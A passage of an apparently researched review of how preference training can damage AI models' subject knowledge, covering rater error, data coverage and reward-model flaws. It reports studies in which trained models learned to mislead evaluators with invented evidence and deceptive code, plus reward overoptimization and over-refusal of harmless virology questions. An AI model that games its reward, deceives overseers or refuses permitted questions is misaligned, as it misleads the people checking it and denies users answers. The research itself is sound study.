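There is some evidence that people without a view don't answer at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often give answers without a real preference, and find that their inconsistency is skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgments were about values, so the result is only suggestive for judgments about facts.

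Developers sometimes ask several raters about each pair and keep the majority verdict. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this can be defensible for objective facts because of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is even more likely to be right. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. If three independent raters each pick the right answer 40% of the time, the majority picks it only 35% of the time. In the example above, the model's accuracy would drop from 70% to 41%, rather than to 51%.

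Something similar happens in real data. *REALM* (2026) trained models on labels from crowdworkers of very uneven quality. On comments labelled for toxicity, a model trained on the raw labels scored 70.8%, and one trained on the majority label for each comment scored 66.6%.

### Confident wording hides errors

This mechanism does damage only if raters find wrong answers attractive, and a confident tone is one thing that makes them so. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark the errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. The researchers instructed the models to write cautiously or authoritatively, without showing the crowdworkers these instructions. They then checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

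| How the models wrote | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors and got the order backwards, finding the fewest in the authoritative outputs, which had the most. (The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong.) Someone who used these verdicts to choose the more accurate of two outputs would often choose the less accurate one, which is what $q$ below 50% means.

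People who rated the same outputs for overall quality didn't correct for this. In the first experiment, which didn't use the tone instructions, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals did. In the second experiment, the correlation between quality and assertiveness was 0.68.

Some of the gap between crowdworkers and researchers may come from how the study combined its ratings. It generally used the most common verdict among four crowdworkers, so an error that only one of them noticed would not affect the result. The researchers were also not specialists in the outputs' subjects, and the study gives no breakdown by subject.

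### Training a model on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards derived from human judgment or designed to resemble it, then had people evaluate the models' outputs.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers ran RLHF on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two replies. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to read the passage and the argument and decide which answer was right.

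In the second task, the model wrote short programs. There weren't enough human evaluations to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues simulated one. They had noticed that people mostly tested programs on a few simple inputs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, about 34 on average.

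RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people much more likely to believe them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
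| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540).

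The trained models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to make up more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

With an error rate of 58.5%, the evaluators picked the right answer only about 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing and down from 57% before training. In the log-odds formula, $q$ is a fixed property of the raters and the subject, but here it fell below a half because the model had changed. A developer who collected new preferences on the trained model's arguments would be training on judgments that favor the wrong answer more often than the right one.

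Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy went up, and the models misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the original reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

However, the study does not show a loss of knowledge. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is closer to the 50% row of the table than to the rows below it. The raters' difficulty also reflects a lack of time more than a lack of expertise. The official answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could answer these questions with enough time to read properly. More reading time would not help most people check a dose of warfarin, because they lack the medical knowledge.

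### How often raters and experts agree

To apply the formula to a real subject, we would need to know $q$, the probability that the raters pick the right answer, but published figures usually measure how often raters agree.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, report that human annotators agreed with experts about 70% of the time, and AI annotators about 64%. Both numbers are less informative than they seem, given the details in the paper's appendix. The "experts" were highly educated in-house staff with several rounds of annotation training, not doctors or lawyers. Both the experts and annotators from the general public judged 209 pairs of answers on general knowledge, logic, maths and other topics, and could call a tie.

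Most of the disagreements involved a tie, and the two groups picked opposite winners in only 4.5% of pairs. When Yan and colleagues left out ties, agreement rose to 77%, and the groups picked opposite winners in 6.5% of pairs. If the in-house staff were always right, the public picked the right winner about 92% of the time when both groups had a preference. This is encouraging for preference training on everyday questions, but the public's accuracy in a difficult subject could be much lower than this overall figure.

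The 64% can't be compared with the 70%, since it comes from a separate set of 85 pairs chosen mainly because the two human groups had disagreed about them. On those pairs, the AI annotator, which was mostly GPT-4, agreed with the public only 44% of the time, so it sided more often with the trained staff.

Agreement among ordinary raters is even less informative. If two raters independently pick the right answer with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time, which is what we would expect if each was right 84% of the time, but also if each was right 16% of the time. A developer who checks only whether raters agree cannot distinguish a subject the raters understand from one in which they all pick the same wrong answers.

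There is little evidence on how agreement varies by subject. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), volunteers without special expertise chose the more helpful of two replies to online forum posts. They agreed 77.2% of the time on cooking and 69.3% on engineering. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 60 items per subject, it could easily be due to chance.

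Expertise seems to affect how readily people defer to a machine. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to reconsider cases in which an AI judge had disagreed with them about whether an answer was relevant. Experts in fields close to the topic deferred to the judge significantly more often than specialists in it.

### Language models as raters

Many preference datasets now come from AI raters, which have more medical knowledge than most crowdworkers. This could remove much of the problem if the raters can apply that knowledge.

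*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine for which experts had supplied the right labels. Among the four models that didn't use extended reasoning, the best accuracy was about 70% on each of the two finance tasks and 79.5% on the biomedical one. In law, it was 86.5% for identifying clauses in contracts but only 47.5% for deciding what function a passage serves in a court's decision. "Law" may therefore be too broad a category for deciding whether an AI rater is reliable.

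The two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were usually only slightly better. Accuracy improved when three models discussed their labels, although Claude rarely changed its label even when another model had the right one. All six models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current raters. The tasks also required applying a set of guidelines rather than choosing the better of two answers.

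A more recent test in medicine found a smaller gap. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, had four language models answer exam questions without the multiple-choice options. Medical experts and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were given the official answers and marked the models' answers right or wrong.

Agreement between the experts and the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.649, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge passed 270 of 743 answers and the experts passed 220. These figures imply that they agreed on about 84% of answers, and that the judge passed about 83 answers that the experts failed and failed about 33 that the experts passed.

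The judge was therefore too lenient, which is more worrying than being too strict because training would reinforce the wrong answers it passed. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found that the AI judge had relied more on overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the reply, while the human experts noticed clinically important mistakes and misused medical terms. Some of the disagreements were about poor Polish, not medical errors.

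### Would better raters solve the problem?

One could reply that developers no longer rely on crowdworkers for difficult subjects, and specialists are available. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) describes how Meta's research lab hired experts in 30 college subjects, through the company Surge AI, for $250 an hour. The work was for a test of reward models, not for training an assistant, but it suggests what specialists can contribute. A rater who checked only the final answer would have approved every answer the experts read, because all had reached the right conclusion. The experts found flawed reasoning in so many that the researchers had to discard about 40% of the examples.

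At $250 an hour, having a specialist spend ten minutes on each of InstructGPT's 33,000 or so prompts would cost about $1.4 million, which is high but not prohibitive. Specialists may not need to label everything. If they pick the right answer 90% of the time and other raters 35%, specialists need to supply only a little over a quarter of the labels to bring the pooled $q$ above 50%. Coyne's recommendation to split the judgment into parts and choose raters to suit each one would save more. Specialists could judge whether an answer is correct and leave its clarity to other raters.

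*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is a first-hand account of using specialists to develop a model. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, built its Thomson model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It paid experts in its fields to work on topics that its existing data covered thinly. The larger model's average score rose from 73.3% to 78.4% on legal tests and from 81.9% to 85.1% on tax, but its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. The experts' work was one part of a long process that included several kinds of training, so these results don't show how much it contributed to the gains, or whether it had anything to do with the loss.

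Specialists can also write a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must include and the mistakes that count against it. A layperson or an AI judge then checks each answer against the list, so an hour of an expert's work can cover thousands of answers to the same question. The official answers in the Polish exam study worked like a very short rubric, and the judge still missed errors not covered in them. A longer rubric would catch more of these errors, but only the ones its writer had thought of.

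A second reply is that experts disagree too, but how much they disagree depends on what they are judging. In the Polish study, the experts had a kappa of 0.921 on shared control questions after the researchers removed one outlier. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated emotional support from chatbots, and their kappa ranged from 0.80 for soothing the user down to 0.40 for judging whether a reply endorsed what the user said. AI judges did about as well as one could hope on those ratings, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 against the experts' average. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), experts agreed only moderately about which replies suited an online community, and AI judges matched the majority about 78% of the time. Hiring experts may add little on questions of tone or taste, but it should help much more with drug doses, where there is a right answer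 and experts mostly know it.

Two studies show that access to evidence isn't enough when raters have to hurry. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. They earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both outputs for seven kinds of error. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the relevant passage, or could run the program, but were also short of time. Neither study shows what a careful layperson could do with a search engine and half an hour. In subjects where the facts are easy to look up, paying ordinary raters for more time might work as well as hiring specialists, and cost less.

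### No direct test of rater expertise

No public study appears to have varied raters' expertise by subject and then measured the trained model's accuracy in each. Wen and colleagues trained models and measured the results but did not vary the evaluators' ability, which they list as a limitation. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the outputs, and their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive comes from comparing Llama 2 with another company's models, which differ from it in many other ways.

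*REALM* comes closest to a direct test. It evaluated a training method that estimates each rater's reliability. The method beat the alternatives by up to 7.7 points on three datasets with raters of uneven quality, but made almost no difference on a fourth, whose raters were all trained to a similar standard. So unreliable raters can make a model worse, and training that accounts for their reliability can recover some of the loss. However, these models learned to assign labels such as "toxic" rather than to write answers that people prefer, and the datasets did not compare subject areas. A direct test would train the same starting model twice, once on specialists' choices and once on laypeople's, using the same pairs of answers.

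## Second suspected cause: subjects the training data barely cover

Preference training may also harm a subject because the preference data barely cover it. All subjects share the same weights, so training on other subjects can change the model's answers in this one, and the data contain little to show whether those answers are getting better or worse.

### How an uncovered subject can change

The KL penalty should discourage such changes, but it is an average over the training prompts. If a subject makes up a share $s$ of them, then

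$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{average}} = s\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{subject}} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Suppose pharmacology makes up 0.1% of the prompts, or 40 out of 40,000, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The model gives the right answer to pharmacology questions 70% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time. An update that improves answers in other subjects happens to cut the 70% to 5%. The KL divergence on pharmacology prompts is then

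$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.70} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.30} \approx 0.96,$$

which costs 0.48 after multiplying by $\beta$. If right answers have one point more reward than wrong ones, the model also loses 0.65 points of reward. That makes 1.13 points per pharmacology prompt, but only 0.0011 points when averaged over all prompts. The update therefore improves the training objective if it raises the average reward elsewhere by slightly more than that. If pharmacology made up 20% of the prompts, the same damage would cost 0.23 points, and training would almost certainly avoid it. With no pharmacology prompts at all, it would cost nothing.

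This shows only that the objective permits the damage. The ideal solution treats each prompt separately, and a large network may have enough capacity to improve its cooking advice without affecting its knowledge of pharmacology.

A small example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how shared weights can change the probability of an answer that no rater saw. A model chooses between three answers using two weights. Answer A's score is the first weight, C's is the second, and B's is the average of the two. Both weights start at 1, so each answer has a probability of one third. Raters compare only A and B and prefer B, so training lowers the first weight and raises the second. If the weights reach 0 and 2, the probabilities become 9% for A, 24% for B and 67% for C. C is now twice as likely, although no rater saw it, and B is less likely than before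 training even though raters preferred it.

Song and colleagues use this setting to explain how DPO can find good answers that are missing from its data, but DPO could also promote bad ones in the same way. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that a DPO step leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer is absent from the data. This result cannot hold in general for a model that uses the same weights to compute the probabilities of different answers.

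### What preference datasets contain

Few preference datasets include the number of examples per subject. The usual labels describe the kind of task, so a question about warfarin and one about Roman emperors both get the label "information seeking".

HH-RLHF, an early set of human judgments from Anthropic, has two parts. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) counts 118,000 training examples about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. Stanford Human Preferences comes closer to dividing its examples by subject, with 385,000 preferences between Reddit replies in 18 areas, according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024).

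UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 supplied the judgments. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper introducing it, reports 255,864 pieces of written feedback, about four per prompt. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) lists six sources for the prompts, including collections of user conversations and test sets such as TruthfulQA. Coverage of a subject can depend on a single source. For example, *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that coding questions came from only one of the collections.

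*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort several datasets into 12 kinds of task. Information seeking was the largest category in each, at 49% of UltraFeedback and 38% of the Tülu 3 mixture. Maths was 17% of the Tülu mixture and 29% of a general-purpose set called ORPO. Editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%.

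The most detailed counts are for HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2025. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, divide its 40,476 pairs as follows:

| Part | Pairs | Share | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | No specialist requirement |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Experience in software engineering |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluent speakers |
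| Science, technology, engineering and maths | 4,918 | 12.2% | Degree in a relevant subject |

The paper also gives shares for individual languages, some of which have few pairs. Polish makes up 2.2% of the multilingual part, or about 180 pairs. The programming language R has about 100. Swahili isn't among the 13 natural languages, so it has no pairs in the multilingual part. The paper gives no such breakdown for the science part, so readers can't tell how many of its 4,918 pairs concern medicine.

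These proportions are only loosely related to what people ask assistants. Wang and colleagues took the general and science prompts from WildChat, a log of a million real conversations that ended in April 2024, but sampled them to cover a range of topics and levels of difficulty. The mix of languages is closer to actual use because it follows the shares in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users posted online. Thin coverage of a language therefore partly reflects low demand. Even when overall demand is low, thin coverage can still matter to particular users, such as a hospital whose staff may ask an assistant about almost nothing but medicine.

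### Missing answers and missing subjects

There is a body of theory about "coverage" in preference training, but it mostly concerns missing answers to the training prompts. Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest factor $C$ by which a new model could multiply the starting model's probability of an answer:

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C.$$

They prove that DPO needs such a limit on every model it might produce, while RLHF needs one only for models within a certain KL distance of the starting point. When the relevant limit holds, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most proportional to $C$ times the square root of the average squared error in the rewards. When coverage is poor, a small error in the rewards can therefore leave the trained model far worse than the best possible one.

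Their proof that DPO can fail also uses three answers, A, B and C. Suppose the starting model gives A and B 50% each and never gives C. A and B are equally good, so the ideal model would keep the same probabilities. DPO's implied reward for both A and B is 0.05 points too low, which looks like an excellent fit. But with $\beta$ at 0.5, that error multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, so they fall to about 45%. The remaining 10% or so goes to C, although the data contain no information about it.

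RLHF is better protected because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. If the model started to give answer C, training would sample that answer and the KL penalty would apply to it. Song and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the RLHF solution can't exceed $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. DPO usually trains on data fixed in advance, so it has no such check.

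An experiment on HH-RLHF fits this account. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that as DPO moved a model further from its starting point, the model kept getting better at predicting raters' choices between ready-made answers. But its win rate, the share of its own answers that beat the starting model's, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the reward and the win rate rose together.

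But on-policy training samples new answers only to the prompts in its dataset. If none of those prompts concern pharmacology, neither method will detect that the pharmacology answers are getting worse. The coverage theorems do not address this, since they apply only to prompts that can occur in training.

Song and colleagues also tested DPO on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback. The model's MMLU score went from 65.7% to 65.8%, and with an added on-policy KL penalty it stayed at 65.7%. But they trained only the last four layers, which probably limited any harm to other subjects.

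### Distance from the starting model as a predictor

If the damage comes from drift, a model that drifts less should lose less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty. They tested the model on six unrelated sets of questions, including MMLU.

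Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task and left scores on the old tasks nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but scored much lower on the old ones, especially after training on maths.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that they could train many times. They first trained it to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even number as a correct label for an even digit and any odd number for an odd one. They measured forgetting by how much accuracy the network lost on clothing.

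The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's outputs had changed on the *new* task, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new models. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for the size of the change in the weights, depending on the measure, and 52% to 55% for changes in the network's internal activity. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

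The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning tends to change a model less. Suppose the network gives a picture of a 4 an even label 80% of the time, including "0" 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens the even labels it already produces. The nearest fully correct model drops the odd labels and keeps the even ones in the same proportions, and its KL divergence from the old model is $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$. Fine-tuning on examples that always use "0" produces an equally correct model, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05) = 3.0$. When the researchers chose fine-tuning labels to minimize this divergence, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

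This is fairly reassuring about preference training. A KL penalty on the training prompts may indirectly protect other subjects by keeping the whole model close to its starting point. The penalty in RLHF measures the divergence in the opposite direction, but the divergence in that direction explained 93% of the forgetting in the small network.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a correctness reward gives every right answer the same score, whereas a reward model usually scores one right answer above another because of its style, so training keeps pushing the model toward the higher-scoring style. Second, the results are less favourable for offline methods, which train on ready-made answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, on the chemistry questions. SimPO moved the model about as far as fine-tuning did and caused similar forgetting.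 DPO's reference model may reduce forgetting, but the comparison didn't include DPO.

### Replications and objections

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions with another model's answers raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

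They disagree with part of Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. In their experiments, the KL divergence did not always predict forgetting, and removing the KL penalty made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data instead. Fine-tuning on answers that the model wrote before training caused severe forgetting, but fine-tuning on new answers that it wrote at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none.

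A more serious objection is that the fine-tuning in these comparisons was too aggressive. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated several of the experiments with lower learning rates, which make each update smaller, and smaller batches, which allow more updates. In one of Shenfeld's later settings, the gentler version scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on the old ones. In the Llama experiment with the 38.5-point loss, a gentler version matched reinforcement learning on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere.

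Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that the model learned too little, even with more passes through the data. The smaller batches may explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a model can avoid forgetting without on-policy data. They fit better with the idea that distance from the starting model matters, since gentler updates probably keep that distance smaller.

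In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that their reinforcement-learning model kept more of its old skills than the fine-tuned one, even though its KL divergence was larger. This may not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, because they measured the divergence on the old tasks and the rule uses the divergence on the new one. They also studied only one 3-billion-parameter model.

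*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests why training on correct answers can still do harm. In a simple mathematical model of fine-tuning, learning the style of correct examples shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Preference data are full of differences in style, so DPO might have a similar effect, although the paper doesn't test this.

All these studies average forgetting over a few broad tests. They can therefore help a developer guess how much a model will forget overall, but not whether it will forget more about virology or history.

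### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT was to give the training objective a direct interest in text outside the preference data. Alongside RLHF, the model kept practising next-word prediction on pretraining text. This adds a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

Here $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. The term penalizes an update that makes the model worse at predicting pharmacology textbooks, even when no preference prompt mentions a drug. Rare subjects still have little weight, but pretraining text covers far more of them than the roughly 31,000 customer prompts that OpenAI used for the reinforcement-learning stage.

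Mixing ordinary text into the training recovered most of the points that InstructGPT had lost in reading and translation, and it worked better than a much stronger KL penalty. It is less clear that it restored any knowledge, because it may instead have brought back GPT-3's tendency to continue a pattern, which helps on tests that begin with solved examples. It also does nothing to correct bad judgments in the preference data, so a model could still predict textbooks well while giving users the wrong answers that raters liked.

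Later work on replay (training on some old material alongside the new) supports the general idea. In a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that fine-tuning on the new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour completely. Including old examples prevents this.

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the current model answer some earlier prompts, then add the high-scoring answers to the fine-tuning data. They attribute the benefit to training the model on its own answers. But replaying its low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay, so answer quality also matters.

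### Preference training on code alone

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who trained each of two models on several preference datasets with the same settings. Both models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on Tülu data. One preference dataset contained only programming questions, so it covered no other subject. The table compares it with the broad Tülu 3 mixture.

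| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Broad data | Code only | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Broad data | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming | 57.9 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 62.3 | 63.5 | 60.0 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 28.4 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 30.4 |
| MATH, contest problems | 12.1 | 22.7 | 15.1 | 36.2 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
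| ARC, school science | 55.0 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 59.6 |
| HellaSwag, likely next events | 60.4 | 64.9 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 61.2 |
| WinoGrande, resolving pronouns | 76.4 | 75.3 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 70.5 |

After code-only training, Llama lost 2.3 points on MMLU and 9.9 on ARC. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 2.3-point drop is about four standard errors, too large to be sampling noise. Llama's scores on these tests rose with the broad data, which suggests the narrow data caused the losses. Qwen went through the same code-only training and lost almost nothing except on WinoGrande.

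Even Llama's lower scores may not reflect lost knowledge. Its accuracy fell by ten points on school science but rose slightly on graduate science, which a loss of science knowledge would not easily explain. The standard versions of ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande compare the probabilities of whole passages of text, whereas MMLU usually compares those of single answer letters. Training on code could have distorted the model's probabilities for ordinary prose, which would lower scores on those first three benchmarks most.

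A lack of coverage does not reliably predict a loss of knowledge. Qwen kept its knowledge of subjects that were absent from the preference data, and Llama even improved at maths. Broad mixtures also contain very little on most of MMLU's 57 subjects, yet overall scores usually hold steady or rise. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in widely used models than older research on fine-tuning had led them to expect. They did find losses in Culture and Knowledge, but these can't show whether poor coverage was the cause, because nobody has matched those categories to the contents of the training data.

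The strongest evidence that thin coverage causes knowledge loss is the drop in other languages after DPO in a specialized field, where nearly all the data may have been in one language. A whole language is a much bigger gap than a missing school subject, since an English question about virology has a lot in common with an English question about cooking. For ordinary subjects, the model most likely changes little and keeps its knowledge, though narrow data and aggressive training settings make that less likely. Removing the 4,918 science pairs from HelpSteer3, retraining and comparing the science scores would test this cause much more directly than anything above.

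### Safety data and refusals

Some subjects may have the opposite problem, with plenty of preference data that reward the model for not answering. Developers want the model to refuse requests for help making a dangerous virus, and these resemble ordinary virology questions. Chemistry questions can similarly resemble requests for help making weapons or drugs. In medicine and law, raters may prefer an answer that sends the user to a professional.

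How often this happens will depend on the dataset. About a quarter of HH-RLHF's training examples concern harmlessness, while Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts from HelpSteer3. Neither breakdown shows how many of the safety examples are virology or chemistry questions.

Suppose a model answers a harmless virology question correctly 70% of the time, gives a wrong answer 28% of the time and refuses 2% of the time. The reward model has learned to score refusals on this topic two points above any answer. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the refusal's odds grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55:

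| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70% | 34% |
| Wrong answer | 28% | 14% |
| Refusal | 2% | 53% |

Measured accuracy halves, but the model is right on 71% of the questions it attempts, the same as before preference training. Half the users who ask the question now get no answer, yet a multiple-choice test scored only on the probabilities of the letters A to D could miss the change entirely.

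There is evidence that preference training can raise refusals in general. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B declined more often after DPO, and InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. These are overall results, so they don't show whether refusals rise more in virology than in botany. To find out, a tester would ask the checkpoints from before and after preference training harmless questions in each subject, and record refusals separately from wrong answers. Accuracy on attempted questions can mislead, because a model that mostly refuses when it is unsure will seem to have become more accurate. Comparing the checkpoints only on questions that both attempt is safer.

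## Third suspected cause: errors the reward model cannot see

Even with expert raters and broad data, preference training could still damage knowledge of some subjects more than others, because the language model trains on the reward model's scores, not directly on the raters' choices. The reward model can score answers in a subject wrongly even if every label it learned from was right.

### Shortcuts learned from correct labels

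A label records which of two answers is better, but not why. Suppose specialists have labelled every pair correctly, and the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs across all subjects. In cooking, the reward model can detect mistakes. In pharmacology, it can't distinguish true claims from false ones, so length is its best predictor of the label. If the longer answer is better in only 40% of pharmacology pairs, perhaps because invented detail makes wrong answers longer, the reward model will score the worse answer higher in 60% of them. With few pharmacology pairs in the data, training on their labels will do little to correct this.

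Some reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one, which lets researchers check their reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed critiques behind 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the reward model called both answers factually correct and chose the better-structured one. The human critic had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors. The percentages are approximate because a language model decided whether each critique matched the human one, and a critique can be sound without matching.

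DPO has an implicit reward model rather than a separate one. The reward of an answer is $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so it depends on the probability of those exact words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that raising this reward for one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models. The separate reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated answers. On maths and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit ones did about as well or better. DPO therefore seems more sensitive to wording, but not clearly worse on unfamiliar subjects.

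### How selection magnifies a small error

A reward model can be right in most comparisons and still do harm, because training favors the answers it scores highest. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

Suppose 65% of a model's answers to a medical question are right, 33% are wrong in ways the reward model can detect, and 2% contain a false claim in a style that it scores above everything else. It ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 94% of comparisons (33 out of 35). The kept answer is right if the sample contains at least one right answer and none of the 2%, which has probability $0.98^n - 0.33^n$:

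| Answers sampled | Kept answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |
| 256 | 0.6% |

A little selection raises accuracy a lot, but more selection cancels the gain and then pushes accuracy far below where it started. Weakening the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. If the three kinds of answer have rewards of 1, 0 and 2, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the ideal model's accuracy from 77% to 37%.

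Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, which they called overoptimization. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the data for smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimized against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed the curve

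$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

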